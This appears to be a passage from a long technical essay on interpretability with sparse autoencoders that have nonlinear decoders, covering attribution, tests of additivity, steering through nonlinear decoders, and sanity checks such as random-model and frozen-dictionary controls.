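A decoder with ReLU hidden units has no products to list. It divides the space of codes into regions, within each of which the same hidden units are above zero. Inside a region, the decoder is linear apart from a constant:

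x̂ = β + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₙvₙ

Gradient times activation gives each latent the attribution zᵢvᵢ. These attributions hold only within the region, since β and every vᵢ can change when a hidden unit switches on or off. They also omit β, which can make up much of the reconstruction.

Gradient times activation can differ greatly from the effect of removing a latent, as the earlier tens-and-units decoder shows. That decoder packs two digits into one latent, so z = 37 produces 3d₁ + 7d₂. Near 37, a small increase in z changes only the units digit, so the gradient is d₂ and gradient times activation is 37d₂. The gradient has no d₁ component, yet removing the latent removes the entire 3d₁ term.

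Integrated gradients recovers 3d₁ + 7d₂ if it averages the gradient over enough points. The tens digit changes only in three short intervals between 0 and 37, so an average over too few points can miss them. With ten evenly spaced points (1.85, 5.55, ..., 35.15), only 9.25 falls in one of these intervals, and the estimate is 3.7d₁, with no d₂ component.

Removal can also miss an effect when two latents are interchangeable. Consider the output

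1 − ReLU(1 − z₁ − z₂)

with both latents equal to 1. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either latent goes to zero, so removal gives each an effect of zero. The gradients are zero too. Removing both latents lowers the output to 0. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value each assign 0.5 to both.

One can check whether the gradient is safe to use for a given latent by gradually lowering the latent to zero and seeing whether any hidden unit switches on or off. If none does, gradient times activation gives exactly the same attribution as removing the latent. If many do, the gradient is accurate only near the current code.

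After a reader raised the issue, Abraham said a major limitation of deep sparse autoencoders is that the extra nonlinearities obscure how latents relate to earlier and later mechanisms in the model. Abraham thinks this may be acceptable if the latents are more meaningful, because researchers can still study where they are active and test explanations of them. That trade-off would suit researchers who want to describe the contents of an activation, but not those who want to trace a circuit through it.

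### Measuring the departure from additivity

A nonlinear decoder may behave almost additively on real codes, in which case these disagreements would be small. To find out, a researcher can take an activation's code, keep each active latent with probability one half, set the rest to zero, and decode the result. After repeating this for many random subsets S, the researcher fits the best additive prediction:

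x̂(S) ≈ m + the sum of vᵢ over the latents in S

where m and the vᵢ are vectors chosen to minimise the squared error. The measure is the share of the output's variance that this prediction leaves unexplained, tested on new subsets. It is zero for a linear decoder. It is also zero for a sum of curves, because each latent is either absent or at its original value.

In the two-latent example, the best additive prediction gives the latents 2a + 1.5c and 3b + 1.5c, with a constant of −0.75c, and is off by 0.75c on each of the four subsets. If a, b and c are perpendicular and have length 1, this prediction leaves about 11% of the variance unexplained, although the interaction, 3c, makes up 41% of the full reconstruction's squared length. A small residual does not mean that the interaction is small, because the additive prediction accounts for much of it.

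The interaction in the full code is therefore also worth measuring. One can decode each active latent alone, add up the changes from the empty code, and subtract the total from the change that the full code produces. In the example, the remainder is 3c. With 64 active latents, this takes 66 decoder evaluations.

Both measures use codes that the encoder might never output, such as a code with only one active latent. An alternative is to fit a sum of single-latent curves to the decoder's outputs on codes the encoder produces from real data. This fit can miss an interaction between latents that usually occur together. For instance, if z₂ always equals z₁, their product is z₁², which a curve for one latent can reproduce.

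Derivatives can also be used to test whether a smooth decoder is additive. It is additive if all its mixed second derivatives are zero, which means that the effect of a small change in one latent never depends on another latent. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) constrains partial derivatives of a decoder to limit how concepts interact while still allowing some interaction. But a ReLU decoder's mixed second derivatives are zero inside every linear region, so this test would miss all the interactions. It still works to compare the decoder's output when both latents are active, when each is active alone, and when neither is.

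*A Priori Estimation of the Non-Linear Compression Potential* (2026) measures how far the decoder departs from linearity in autoencoders for turbulent flows. It replaces the trained decoder with its linear approximation at the zero code and computes how much the outputs differ. By this measure, a decoder that sums a separate curve for each latent would score as nonlinear, even though its latents don't interact.

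Nobody appears to have reported the share that the best additive fit leaves unexplained for a nonlinear sparse dictionary's decoder. The closest measure is the SAE Additivity Residual of Ma and colleagues, which applies the same calculation to the model's behaviour in their subset-removal experiments. The median residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour they tested. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the median was about 2%, compared with 12% when they randomly rotated the same contributions into new axes. Their decoders are linear, so these residuals do not measure how much a nonlinear decoder would add.

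The measure could also test Abraham's suggestion that the hidden layers only group linear features and ungroup them again. If the decoder ungroups each latent separately, the additive fit should leave almost no residual. A large residual would mean that a latent's contribution to the reconstruction depends on which other latents are active.

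## Steering a model through a nonlinear decoder

Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. For example, a researcher might raise a latent for French text and check whether the model starts writing in French. The latent's decoder direction is enough to make this edit if the decoder is linear, but with a nonlinear decoder the researcher has to compute a new edit for every activation.

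### The edit with a linear decoder

To raise latent i by δ, one adds δdᵢ to the activation, whatever the text. A common variant sets the latent to a fixed value α instead. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the steps: encode the activation x, record the reconstruction error x − x̂, set the latent to α, decode, and add the error back. With a linear decoder, most of this cancels and the new activation is

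x + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

The size of this edit depends on the latent's current value, but its direction doesn't. Without adding the error back, the edit would also delete everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

Even a fixed edit can move a model's behaviour the wrong way. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that this happens on many inputs when the edit adds a vector built by contrasting activations for opposite behaviours. The paper attributes the problem to "sharp" directions, along which tiny changes can cause large and erratic swings in the output.

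### The edit with a nonlinear decoder

Let g be the decoder. The procedure has four steps:

1. Encode x to get the code z.
2. Change one or more latents to get z′.
3. Decode both codes.
4. Replace x with x + g(z′) − g(z).

The original activation is g(z) plus the reconstruction error, so the steered activation is g(z′) plus the same error. For a linear decoder, this is equivalent to adding δdᵢ to the original activation.

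When only latent i changes, the edit adds up the decoder's slope along the way:

g(z′) − g(z) = ∫ (∂g/∂zᵢ) dzᵢ, from zᵢ to zᵢ + δ

A linear decoder's slope with respect to latent i is dᵢ everywhere. In a nonlinear decoder, the slope can depend on the other active latents and on latent i's own value.

In the two-latent decoder from the discussion of attribution, z₁a + z₂b + 0.5z₁z₂c, the effect of changing one latent depends on the value of the other. Raising the first latent by 1 adds a when the second is inactive, but a + 1.5c when the second equals 3. The effects of separate edits also don't sum to the effect of making both edits together. Starting from z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 3, raising only the first latent by 1 adds a + 1.5c and raising only the second by 1 adds b + c, for a sum of a + b + 2.5c, but raising both together adds a + b + 3c.

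If the decoder contains a squared term such as z₁²v, doubling the change in z₁ can more than double that term's contribution to the edit. Raising z₁ from 1 to 2 adds 3v, while raising it from 1 to 3 adds 8v.

PolySAE's edits depend on context in both ways, because its decoder adds the latents' contributions together before squaring and cubing them.

### What a curved path gains on a circle

Suppose a concept's values lie on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, and a researcher wants to move an activation from 0° to 90°. The straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), which is only about 0.71 from the origin. A decoder that maps an angle z to (cos z, sin z) keeps the activation on the circle as z changes.

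For a turn of φ degrees, the straight path's midpoint has length cos(φ/2). If the seven weekdays were evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would have length 0.22. The midpoint between opposite points would have length zero, which removes the concept.

The straight path still ends in the right place, so this loss of length affects only partial moves. Reusing the edit from another starting point causes a bigger problem. The vector that moves 0° to 90° is (−1, 1). Adding it to the point at 90° gives (−1, 2), which has length 2.24 and lies at about 117° instead of 180°. No fixed vector produces a quarter turn from every point on the circle, but a decoder with a latent for the angle can compute the right vector for each starting point.

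A linear decoder can also follow the circle if the researcher changes two latents together, setting one to cos t and the other to sin t. But the researcher then has to know the curve, which a suitable nonlinear decoder would have learned.

Some steering methods instead keep the length of the whole activation constant. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) does this because activations at a given layer tend to have similar lengths. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) studied seven language models in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* and found that an activation's angle carries most of the information about concepts, but its length affects how stable steering is.

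Restoring the activation's total length doesn't return its part in the circle's plane to the circle. Suppose that part shrinks from length 1 to 0.71, while the rest of the activation is perpendicular to the plane and has length 5. The whole activation becomes only about 1% shorter, so scaling it back up leaves the part in the plane at about 0.71.

### Curved and straight steering in language models

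In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or along a straight line.

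Along the curve, probability passed from each answer to the next in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-neighbouring answers, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes had more combined probability than any single answer. The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities on unedited prompts and measured how far each steered path deviated from it.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
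|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved paths stayed about 2.8 times closer on average, but some of this gap may come from a difference in how much of the activation each method replaced. Straight steering replaced all of it with a mixture of two averages, which erased anything specific to the prompt, while curved steering replaced only the 64 main components. A straight path within the same 64 components would be a fairer control.

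A second experiment by the same team is less open to this objection. They adjusted a straight path until the model's outputs changed in the natural order, and the adjusted paths bent towards the fitted curve. For weekdays, the adjusted paths matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight path within the 64 components. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24.

Steering along a straight line can also change properties the researcher meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions for the next number took on a similar mean and spread. They then steered activations from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700. On the straight path, predictions centred on 500 had a much larger spread than the original standard deviation of 100. A path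 fitted through activations for intermediate means kept the spread close to 100.

In both studies, the concept has a known order and appears directly in the model's next token. Wurgaft and colleagues note that more abstract behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy, remain untested.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested such behaviours with a method close to the four steps above. The method uses polynomial kernel PCA, which describes an activation by a few coordinates that are polynomial functions of its entries. It shifts these coordinates towards the average for the desired behaviour, maps them back to an activation with an approximate inverse, and adds back what the mapping lost. The coordinates aren't sparse, so this is not steering with a dictionary's latents.

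Across eight traits and two small models, the curved method did better than straight steering in ten of 16 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. On Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering, but raised the rudeness score by only 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 86 for straight steering.

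The largest gain came on Phi-3.5-mini, where the curved method raised the probability of answers that accept correction by 93 points and the straight method raised it by 2. The straight method moved that model by less than 3 points on all four multiple-choice traits, so this baseline may have been poorly tuned. In tests on artificial spheres, the two methods performed similarly at low curvature, and the curved method's advantage grew as curvature increased.

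An edit can also adapt to its starting point without a curved path. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions and move an activation part of the way towards a region's centre μ:

(1 − α)x + αμ

Each path is straight, but its direction depends on where the activation starts. This method steered better than sparse-autoencoder latents in most of the settings tested. But a larger α removes more of the original activation, and none remains at α = 1.

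### PolySAE's steering experiment

None of these methods steers with latents from a sparse dictionary that has a nonlinear decoder. Koromilas and colleagues trained such a dictionary, but the edit they tested was linear. They chose 27 concepts that a pair of latents might express together, such as the Keystone pipeline for the pair "Canada" and "oil". For each pair, they added α(dᵢ + dⱼ) to GPT-2's layer-8 activation at every token. They wrote 12 prompts for each concept, 324 in total, and recorded how highly GPT-2 ranked the target word as the next token.

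Compared with no steering, PolySAE's directions raised the target's rank on 230 prompts (71%) and lowered it on three. When ranks were averaged by concept, PolySAE's directions beat no steering on all 27 concepts and the ordinary dictionary's directions on 21. The target ranked 41.5 places higher on average with PolySAE than with the ordinary dictionary. On a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, GPT-2 continued with "Keystone XL" when steered with PolySAE's directions and "Trans Mountain pipeline" when steered with the ordinary dictionary's. Without steering, it named the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement.

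The edit leaves out the interaction term. Both dᵢ and dⱼ come from the linear part of the decoder, so deleting the squares and cubes after training would not change the results. The experiment therefore shows that training with a polynomial decoder changed the linear directions, apparently for the better.

The paper's other check supports this reading. The sum dᵢ + dⱼ had an average cosine similarity of 0.37 with a direction estimated from sentences with and without the concept, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary dictionary. PolySAE scored higher on 11 concepts and lower on two, and tied on 14.

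The concepts tested may have favored PolySAE, because they came from the paper's own examples of meaningful PolySAE interactions. The published continuations are also only rough evidence of whether steering worked. For the latents "involved" and "support", the target is "community" in one example and "political" in another.

One could test the interaction by comparing dᵢ + dⱼ with the full edit g(z′) − g(z), scaled to the same length. A third edit would replace the interaction part with a random vector of equal length. If the full edit worked best, the interaction would be useful.

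### Where nonlinear edits go wrong

Training fits the decoder only to codes that the encoder outputs, but steering often pushes latents well beyond their usual values. With a linear decoder, an extreme value makes the edit longer without changing its direction. With a cubic decoder, a latent's cubic part might be 1% as long as its linear part at normal strength, but at ten times that strength they would be equally long. ReLU decoders can also extrapolate badly. The tens-and-units decoder described earlier, which packs two digits into one latent, turns a value of 150 into 9d₁ + 60d₂, although neither digit ever exceeds 9.

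Warning signs include a latent value above the highest that ordinary text produces, an edit that grows much faster than δ, and a number of active latents outside the trained range. *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes a sparse steering method that reapplies top-k after changing the code. This keeps the number of active latents within range, but it can switch off a latent that the researcher meant to keep.

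Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering with one latent is often brittle because each latent may cover only part of a curved feature. Changing one alone pushes the activation off the curve, so the latents have to change together. On the circle, raising the sine latent to 1 while the cosine latent stays at 1 gives a point of length 1.41 instead of 1. A nonlinear decoder avoids this if a single latent encodes the whole position. If several latents share the position, the decoder's interaction terms may add arbitrary vectors for combinations that never occurred in training. To detect this, one can count how often the edited combination of latents occurs on real text and check whether the steered activation is unusually far from the nearest real activations.

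The encoder may also fail to recover the edit. Encoding the steered activation and comparing the result with z′ tests for this. The two codes match exactly when δ is zero, so any difference comes from the edit. The target latent may move back towards its old value, or unrelated latents may become active. Linear dictionaries also have this problem because their directions overlap, so the useful comparison is with a linear edit of the same length.

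This check requires the whole steered activation, not just the vector added to it. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) found that encoding a steering vector for corrigibility gave almost the same code as encoding a vector of zeros, because the encoder's bias dominated. Scaling up the vector did not solve the problem.

A poor initial reconstruction can also spoil a nonlinear edit. Suppose an activation lies at 40° on the unit circle, but the encoder places it at 10°. To turn it by 90°, the procedure computes the change from 10° to 100° and adds it to the point at 40°. The result lies at 105° instead of 130° and has length 1.51 instead of 1. With a linear decoder, raising a latent by δ adds the same vector however badly the dictionary reconstructs the activation. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which steers image models, relates the error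 in its edits to the share of variance the dictionary leaves unexplained on each input. That share is also worth checking before a nonlinear edit.

### How dictionary steering compares with simple methods

Nonlinear dictionaries need to steer only modestly well to match ordinary ones. In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text on whether it is fluent, follows the instruction and includes the target concept. They found that simple baselines steered better than sparse autoencoders and that prompting, which asks the model to include the concept, was much more effective.

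Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this result understates how well dictionaries can steer a model. They selected latents for Gemma 2 9B using labelled Stack Exchange posts, kept those with the strongest expected effect on the output, and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. The dictionaries then performed almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting. The method also needs labelled data, which dictionaries otherwise don't require.

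Losing fixed directions matters little when the goal is only to control the output, because a prompt usually works better. It matters more when researchers steer to find out what a latent does, because a prompt can't change one latent and hold the others fixed. A nonlinear edit can, but its result applies to a particular starting code, so researchers have to repeat the test in many contexts.

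## Testing whether the dictionary reports structure in the model

Editing a latent can change a model's output as the latent's explanation predicts, even if the model never computes the property in the explanation. This risk grows with the flexibility of the encoder and decoder, because the dictionary can compute the property itself.

Suppose a model stores two yes-or-no properties of a text. The value p is 1 for legal text, q is 1 for text that contains a citation, and the activation is p·d₁ + q·d₂. A nonlinear dictionary could use the latents p and r, where r is 1 when exactly one of the two properties holds. A small network decoder can recover q from them:

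q = p + r − 2 ReLU(p + r − 1)

The reconstruction is exact, and the explanation "exactly one of the two" predicts r perfectly. A legal text with a citation activates two latents in the ordinary code and one in the code with r, and these counts are reversed for a legal text without a citation. If legal texts usually contain citations, the code with r has the lower L0, so a sparsity penalty can favour it although the model may never compute r.

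A linear decoder can't use this code. The directions d₁ + d₂ for p and d₂ for r work when one latent is active, but when both are active they sum to d₁ + 2d₂ instead of d₁.

### Aligning any network with any algorithm

Research on causal abstraction, which studies whether a network implements a given algorithm, has the same problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines alignment maps, which are invertible functions that rewrite a layer's activation as new coordinates and assign some of them to each variable of the algorithm.

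One of their tasks is indirect object identification. After "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to", the right continuation is "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other name. The test of an alignment map has four steps:

1. Run the model on a base sentence and a source sentence, and apply the map to both activations.
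2. In the base sentence's coordinates, replace those assigned to the variable with the source sentence's.
3. Apply the inverse map and let the model finish its computation.
4. Compare the model's output with what the algorithm would output after the same swap.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of test cases in which the two outputs agree. Training adjusts the map to increase this agreement without changing the model's weights.

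Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
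- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from real inputs. Because different inputs give different activations, an unrestricted map can recover the input from its activation and compute any variable from it. After a swap, the inverse map can output an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

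Their experiments show that training can find very accurate maps, even for networks that fail the fifth condition. On indirect object identification, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy with randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the hierarchical equality task, the network receives four short vectors and must classify whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on a randomly initialised network, compared with about 50% for guessing.

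Two further results suggest how to detect such maps. Accuracy on indirect object identification was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. The complexity a map needed also changed as the 410-million-parameter model trained. A map with eight nonlinear layers was nearly perfect from the start, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own accuracy on the task. The minimum complexity a map needs to succeed is therefore more informative about the model than the success of a very flexible map.

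### What carries over to a sparse dictionary

The theorem doesn't apply directly to sparse dictionaries. An alignment map is trained to agree with an algorithm that the researcher has chosen, whereas a dictionary is trained to reconstruct activations from a sparse code, without using the algorithm. If one of the dictionary's latents matches a variable in a proposed algorithm, that is better evidence than a match produced by training for it.

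The reason the theorem holds does carry over. If an activation preserves nearly everything about the input, a strong encoder can compute many properties of the input that the model doesn't compute. A linear decoder limits the use of these properties because each latent can only add its fixed vector. A network decoder removes that limit, as the latent r shows.

### Train the same dictionary on a random model

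A randomly initialised model has learned nothing, so whatever a dictionary finds there comes from the text, the architecture or the dictionary itself. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* used this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained top-k dictionaries with 32 active latents on each original model and on several randomised versions. Some versions kept the learned token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), and others randomised those too. In a separate control, the researchers kept the trained model but gave it a new random vector every time a token appeared, which removed any consistent link between a token and its input vector.

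Explanation scores for 100 sampled latents per dictionary were similar for the trained and randomised versions of the largest model, while the version with inconsistent embeddings scored close to chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues also found that explanation scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones.

The trained and randomised models did differ on another measure, which was how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. Typical latents from the randomised models responded to a single word, such as "trainers" or "tasks", which is easy to explain but requires no learned computation. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different words and still had accurate explanations.

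If a dictionary scores much better on the trained model than on the random one, the measure reflects something that training added, though any particular latent may be irrelevant to the model. If the scores are similar, the measure can't support a claim about learned structure, but the trained model's latents could still be meaningful.

For a nonlinear decoder, the relevant comparison is between its improvement over a linear decoder on the trained model and its improvement on a random one. If it cuts the error by 15% on the trained model and by 14% on the random one, nearly all of the gain is possible without learned structure. A random network also transforms its inputs nonlinearly, so the gain there could reflect real curvature, but not curvature that the model learned. The study used only linear decoders, and none of the experiments with nonlinear dictionaries described above includes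 this control.

### Compare with frozen dictionaries

The random component can also be in the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared dictionaries of 73,728 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B with three restricted versions. One kept the decoder fixed at random directions, and another kept the encoder's weights fixed. The third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at least 0.8.

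The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active latents. Probing accuracy comes from a classifier that uses one latent. The editing test swaps selected latents between two inputs, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model changes the country but not other facts about the city.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
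|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the restricted versions match full training. Full training explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across two models. It also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Three seeds may be too few to detect real differences in the remaining comparisons.

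Training can also make the soft-frozen decoder much less random. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, but training can move it until its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the starting point and 0.6 with the feature. This may help explain why the decoder's latents scored almost as well on explanations as fully trained ones. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

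A tighter limit supports the paper's argument more strongly. When decoder directions had to keep a similarity of 0.95, the variance explained fell to 0.691, but the editing score was still 0.681. A good editing score therefore doesn't require accurate decoder directions.

The paper's synthetic test also shows that dictionaries can reconstruct data about equally well but recover very different shares of its features. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. All four dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance, but Top-k recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

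Their checklist recommends training all three restricted versions on the same data as the new design, using several seeds, and reporting the gap between the full design and each restricted version separately for each measure. If the full design scores clearly better on a measure, learning the part frozen in the restricted version improved that measure. If the two tie, the measure doesn't depend on what that part learned.

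Freezing the encoder is an especially informative test of a nonlinear dictionary. If a network decoder can reconstruct activations almost as well from random latents as from trained ones, we can learn little about the latents from low error. In the linear case, freezing the encoder reduced the variance explained by more than a third, which provides a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues tested only linear decoders, and the experiments discussed here include no published results from this control for the nonlinear designs described above.

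### Shuffle the labels for nonlinear readouts

Researchers often train a separate classifier, or readout, to test whether activations or latents contain some information. A flexible readout can score well by memorising answers or exploiting how common each answer is. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training an identical readout on randomly assigned labels. Selectivity is the score on the real labels minus the score on the random ones.

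In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the correct answers to 12 simple tasks could be read from the activations of six language models. The readout was a network with 1,024 hidden units, tested on words it had not seen in training. A prediction counted as correct if the answer was among the network's ten highest-ranked tokens, and Nadaf required a selectivity of at least 0.05.

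For naming an object's colour, the readout scored 0.82–0.88 on the six models, but control readouts trained on shuffled colours scored 0.88–0.99. There are few common colours, so a readout that ignores the object and lists the most likely ones will usually include the right answer. The readout's high scores are therefore not evidence that it used information about the object in any of the six models. For naming a word's first letter, the readout scored 0.912 on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and the control scored 0.346, so the readout was using information about the word.

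Because the test words were new, memorised pairs could not have helped the control. Its high scores therefore came from label frequencies. Measuring memorisation would require test items containing words from training.

Dictionary training uses no labels, so this control applies to whatever a researcher fits afterwards. For PolySAE's single-latent classifiers, it would mean shuffling the labels, choosing the best of the 16,384 latents again and training a new classifier. That would show how much of each score comes from searching so many latents. The PolySAE results described earlier don't include this comparison.

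High selectivity shows that the information is present and that the readout can extract it from new inputs, but not that the model uses the information. For example, a classifier for "exactly one of the two" would have high selectivity on the latent r, since r follows a real rule. If selectivity is near zero, the readout's score is not evidence about the model, although a better readout might find the information.

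### Put the reconstruction back into the model

When researchers feed a reconstruction back into the model, they often report the share of the loss recovered, on a scale where replacing the activation with zeros scores 0 and the original activation scores 1. This share can make a poor reconstruction look good. Suppose the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.2 with the reconstruction and reaches 10 with zeros. The share recovered is 97%, but the model now gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. Researchers would do better to report the raw increase in loss as well, at matched L0.

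If the loss barely rises, the reconstruction has kept most of what the model needs to predict that text, but this is not evidence about the individual latents. The code with r would pass because its reconstruction is exact. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, soft-frozen dictionaries also did about as well on this measure as fully trained ReLU ones. A large increase is more decisive because it means the dictionary has lost or distorted something the model uses, however well its latents can be explained.

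The test also doesn't work on random models. Their predictions are poor with or without the reconstruction, so the change in loss is uninformative.

PolySAE did about as well on this test as linear dictionaries, and nearly all of the improvement from Claflin's joint design came from its linear part. The papers on bilinear autoencoders don't report the test.

If a decoder has separate interaction terms, it is useful to substitute the reconstruction with and without them. If leaving them out doesn't raise the loss, the model's predictions don't depend on them. If the loss rises, the comparison should also include a dictionary that was linear from the start of training, because the rest of the nonlinear decoder has learned to work with the interaction terms.

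### Check what happens when a latent changes

The last control tests predictions about edits. Before editing, the researcher writes down how the output should change and on which texts. The edit must then match that prediction better than changes of the same length in random directions and better than edits made with a linear dictionary.

Hoang and colleagues measure a latent's effect by comparing the model's output from the full reconstruction with its output from the reconstruction without that latent. If they used the output from the original activation as the baseline, the measured effect would also include the dictionary's reconstruction error.

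The effects of latents tied to facts, such as a city's country, often varied within a few dimensions across contexts. Latents tied to copying or following a rule given in the prompt mostly had diffuse effects, which makes sense because the output depends on the text to be copied or the rule to be followed. A nonlinear dictionary fails this test if its predictions are wrong more often than a linear dictionary's. A latent's effect changing with context isn't enough to count as failure, since this also happened here with linear decoders.

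A successful prediction is also weaker evidence when the decoder is flexible. Switching off r changes the activation from d₁ to d₁ + d₂ on a legal text without a citation, and from d₂ to zero on a citation outside legal text. The model produces both of the resulting activations for ordinary texts in which "exactly one" is false, so it behaves as the explanation predicts. Sutter and colleagues' random models also passed a test based on edits, though in that case training had directly rewarded success.

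Switching off r adds d₂ in one case and removes it in the other, so both edits change only q. Hoang and colleagues look for a similar pattern in the output scores, where a latent's effects lie along one axis but change sign between contexts. If a simpler description of the edits works equally well, the edits' success is not evidence for the more complicated variable.

Few published experiments isolate the effect of editing the nonlinear part of a dictionary. Koromilas and colleagues report that the interaction directions PolySAE learned steer a model's output towards the combined concept. But each edit in their GPT-2 experiment, described earlier, added the linear directions of two latents, so the experiment doesn't show what the product terms contribute on their own. Claflin edited a latent from the component that combines features, which modestly changed the model's word preferences. The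 papers on bilinear autoencoders leave such experiments to future work.

### Charge for the decoder by matching parameters

Researchers should also test whether a more flexible decoder's benefits justify its complexity. The simplest test is to compare it with a linear dictionary that has the same number of parameters. For Abraham's deep sparse autoencoder, that means a linear dictionary with roughly twice as many latents. For PolySAE on GPT-2, matching the parameter count would add only about 450 latents to the 16,384, so the comparison hardly changes.

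Matching parameters doesn't correct for packing, because a latent that stores two digits still counts as one active latent.

Researchers can also vary the decoder's size. If a few hidden units produce most of the improvement on a trained model but little on a random one, the decoder has probably found simple learned structure. Steady improvement on both as the decoder grows would suggest that the improvement comes from the decoder's flexibility.

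### Count the description length

Description length puts the decoder, the code and the remaining error on one scale. It is the number of bits needed to send a set of activations to someone who has nothing else:

total bits = bits for the decoder + bits for the codes + bits for the errors

Sutter and colleagues mention minimum-description-length readouts as one earlier attempt to balance accuracy against complexity, and the same idea works for a dictionary.

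Abraham's dictionary has 24,576 latents, 128 of them active, and one hidden layer each in its encoder and decoder. Its decoder has about 20 million more weights than a linear decoder for the same latents. At 16 bits per weight, these extra weights take 321 million bits. If each active latent's value takes 8 bits, the last of the 128 adds about 16 bits per token, half for its value and half to identify the latent.

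| Tokens described | Extra decoder cost per token | Active latents it must save per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 321 bits | about 20 |
| 100 million | 3.2 bits | about 0.2 |

The decoder adds a lot to the description length per token when the dataset is small, and almost nothing when it is large. A comparison should therefore state how many tokens it covers, and use tokens that weren't in the training data so that memorisation can't improve the decoder's result.

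The error term makes dictionaries with different L0 comparable. If the errors are normally distributed and spread evenly over GPT-2's 768 dimensions, cutting their variance by 10% saves about 58 bits per token, enough to encode nearly four active latents at the rate above. By the same calculation, PolySAE's top-k version on GPT-2 does worse than the linear dictionary. Its polynomial terms add almost no bits per token when spread over 100 million tokens, but its error is 0.55, compared with 0.52 for the linear dictionary at the same L0, which adds roughly 30 bits per token.

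Measuring description length also removes most of the apparent gain from packing two latents into one. Two latents with ten levels each need 2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 bits for their values, and so does one latent with a hundred levels. Packing still avoids the bits needed to identify a second latent, but if the two are always active together, an efficient code can identify them as a pair.

The total description length excludes the encoder, because the receiver needs only the decoder to turn codes back into activations. A strong encoder can therefore shorten the codes without adding any bits of its own, even if it computes properties that the model doesn't. The shortest description may also use the wrong variables. For example, if legal texts usually contain citations, replacing q with r can save more bits on a large dataset than the extra decoder units add.

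## Deciding whether a nonlinear dictionary explains the model

Researchers usually explain a dictionary by labelling its latents. With a linear decoder, a latent's label and decoder direction fully describe its effect on the reconstruction. A neural network decoder also has hidden layers, which the labels don't describe. One can therefore object that such a dictionary is a second model, and that an explanation of its latents is incomplete without an explanation of the decoder.

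### Riggs's objection and Abraham's answer

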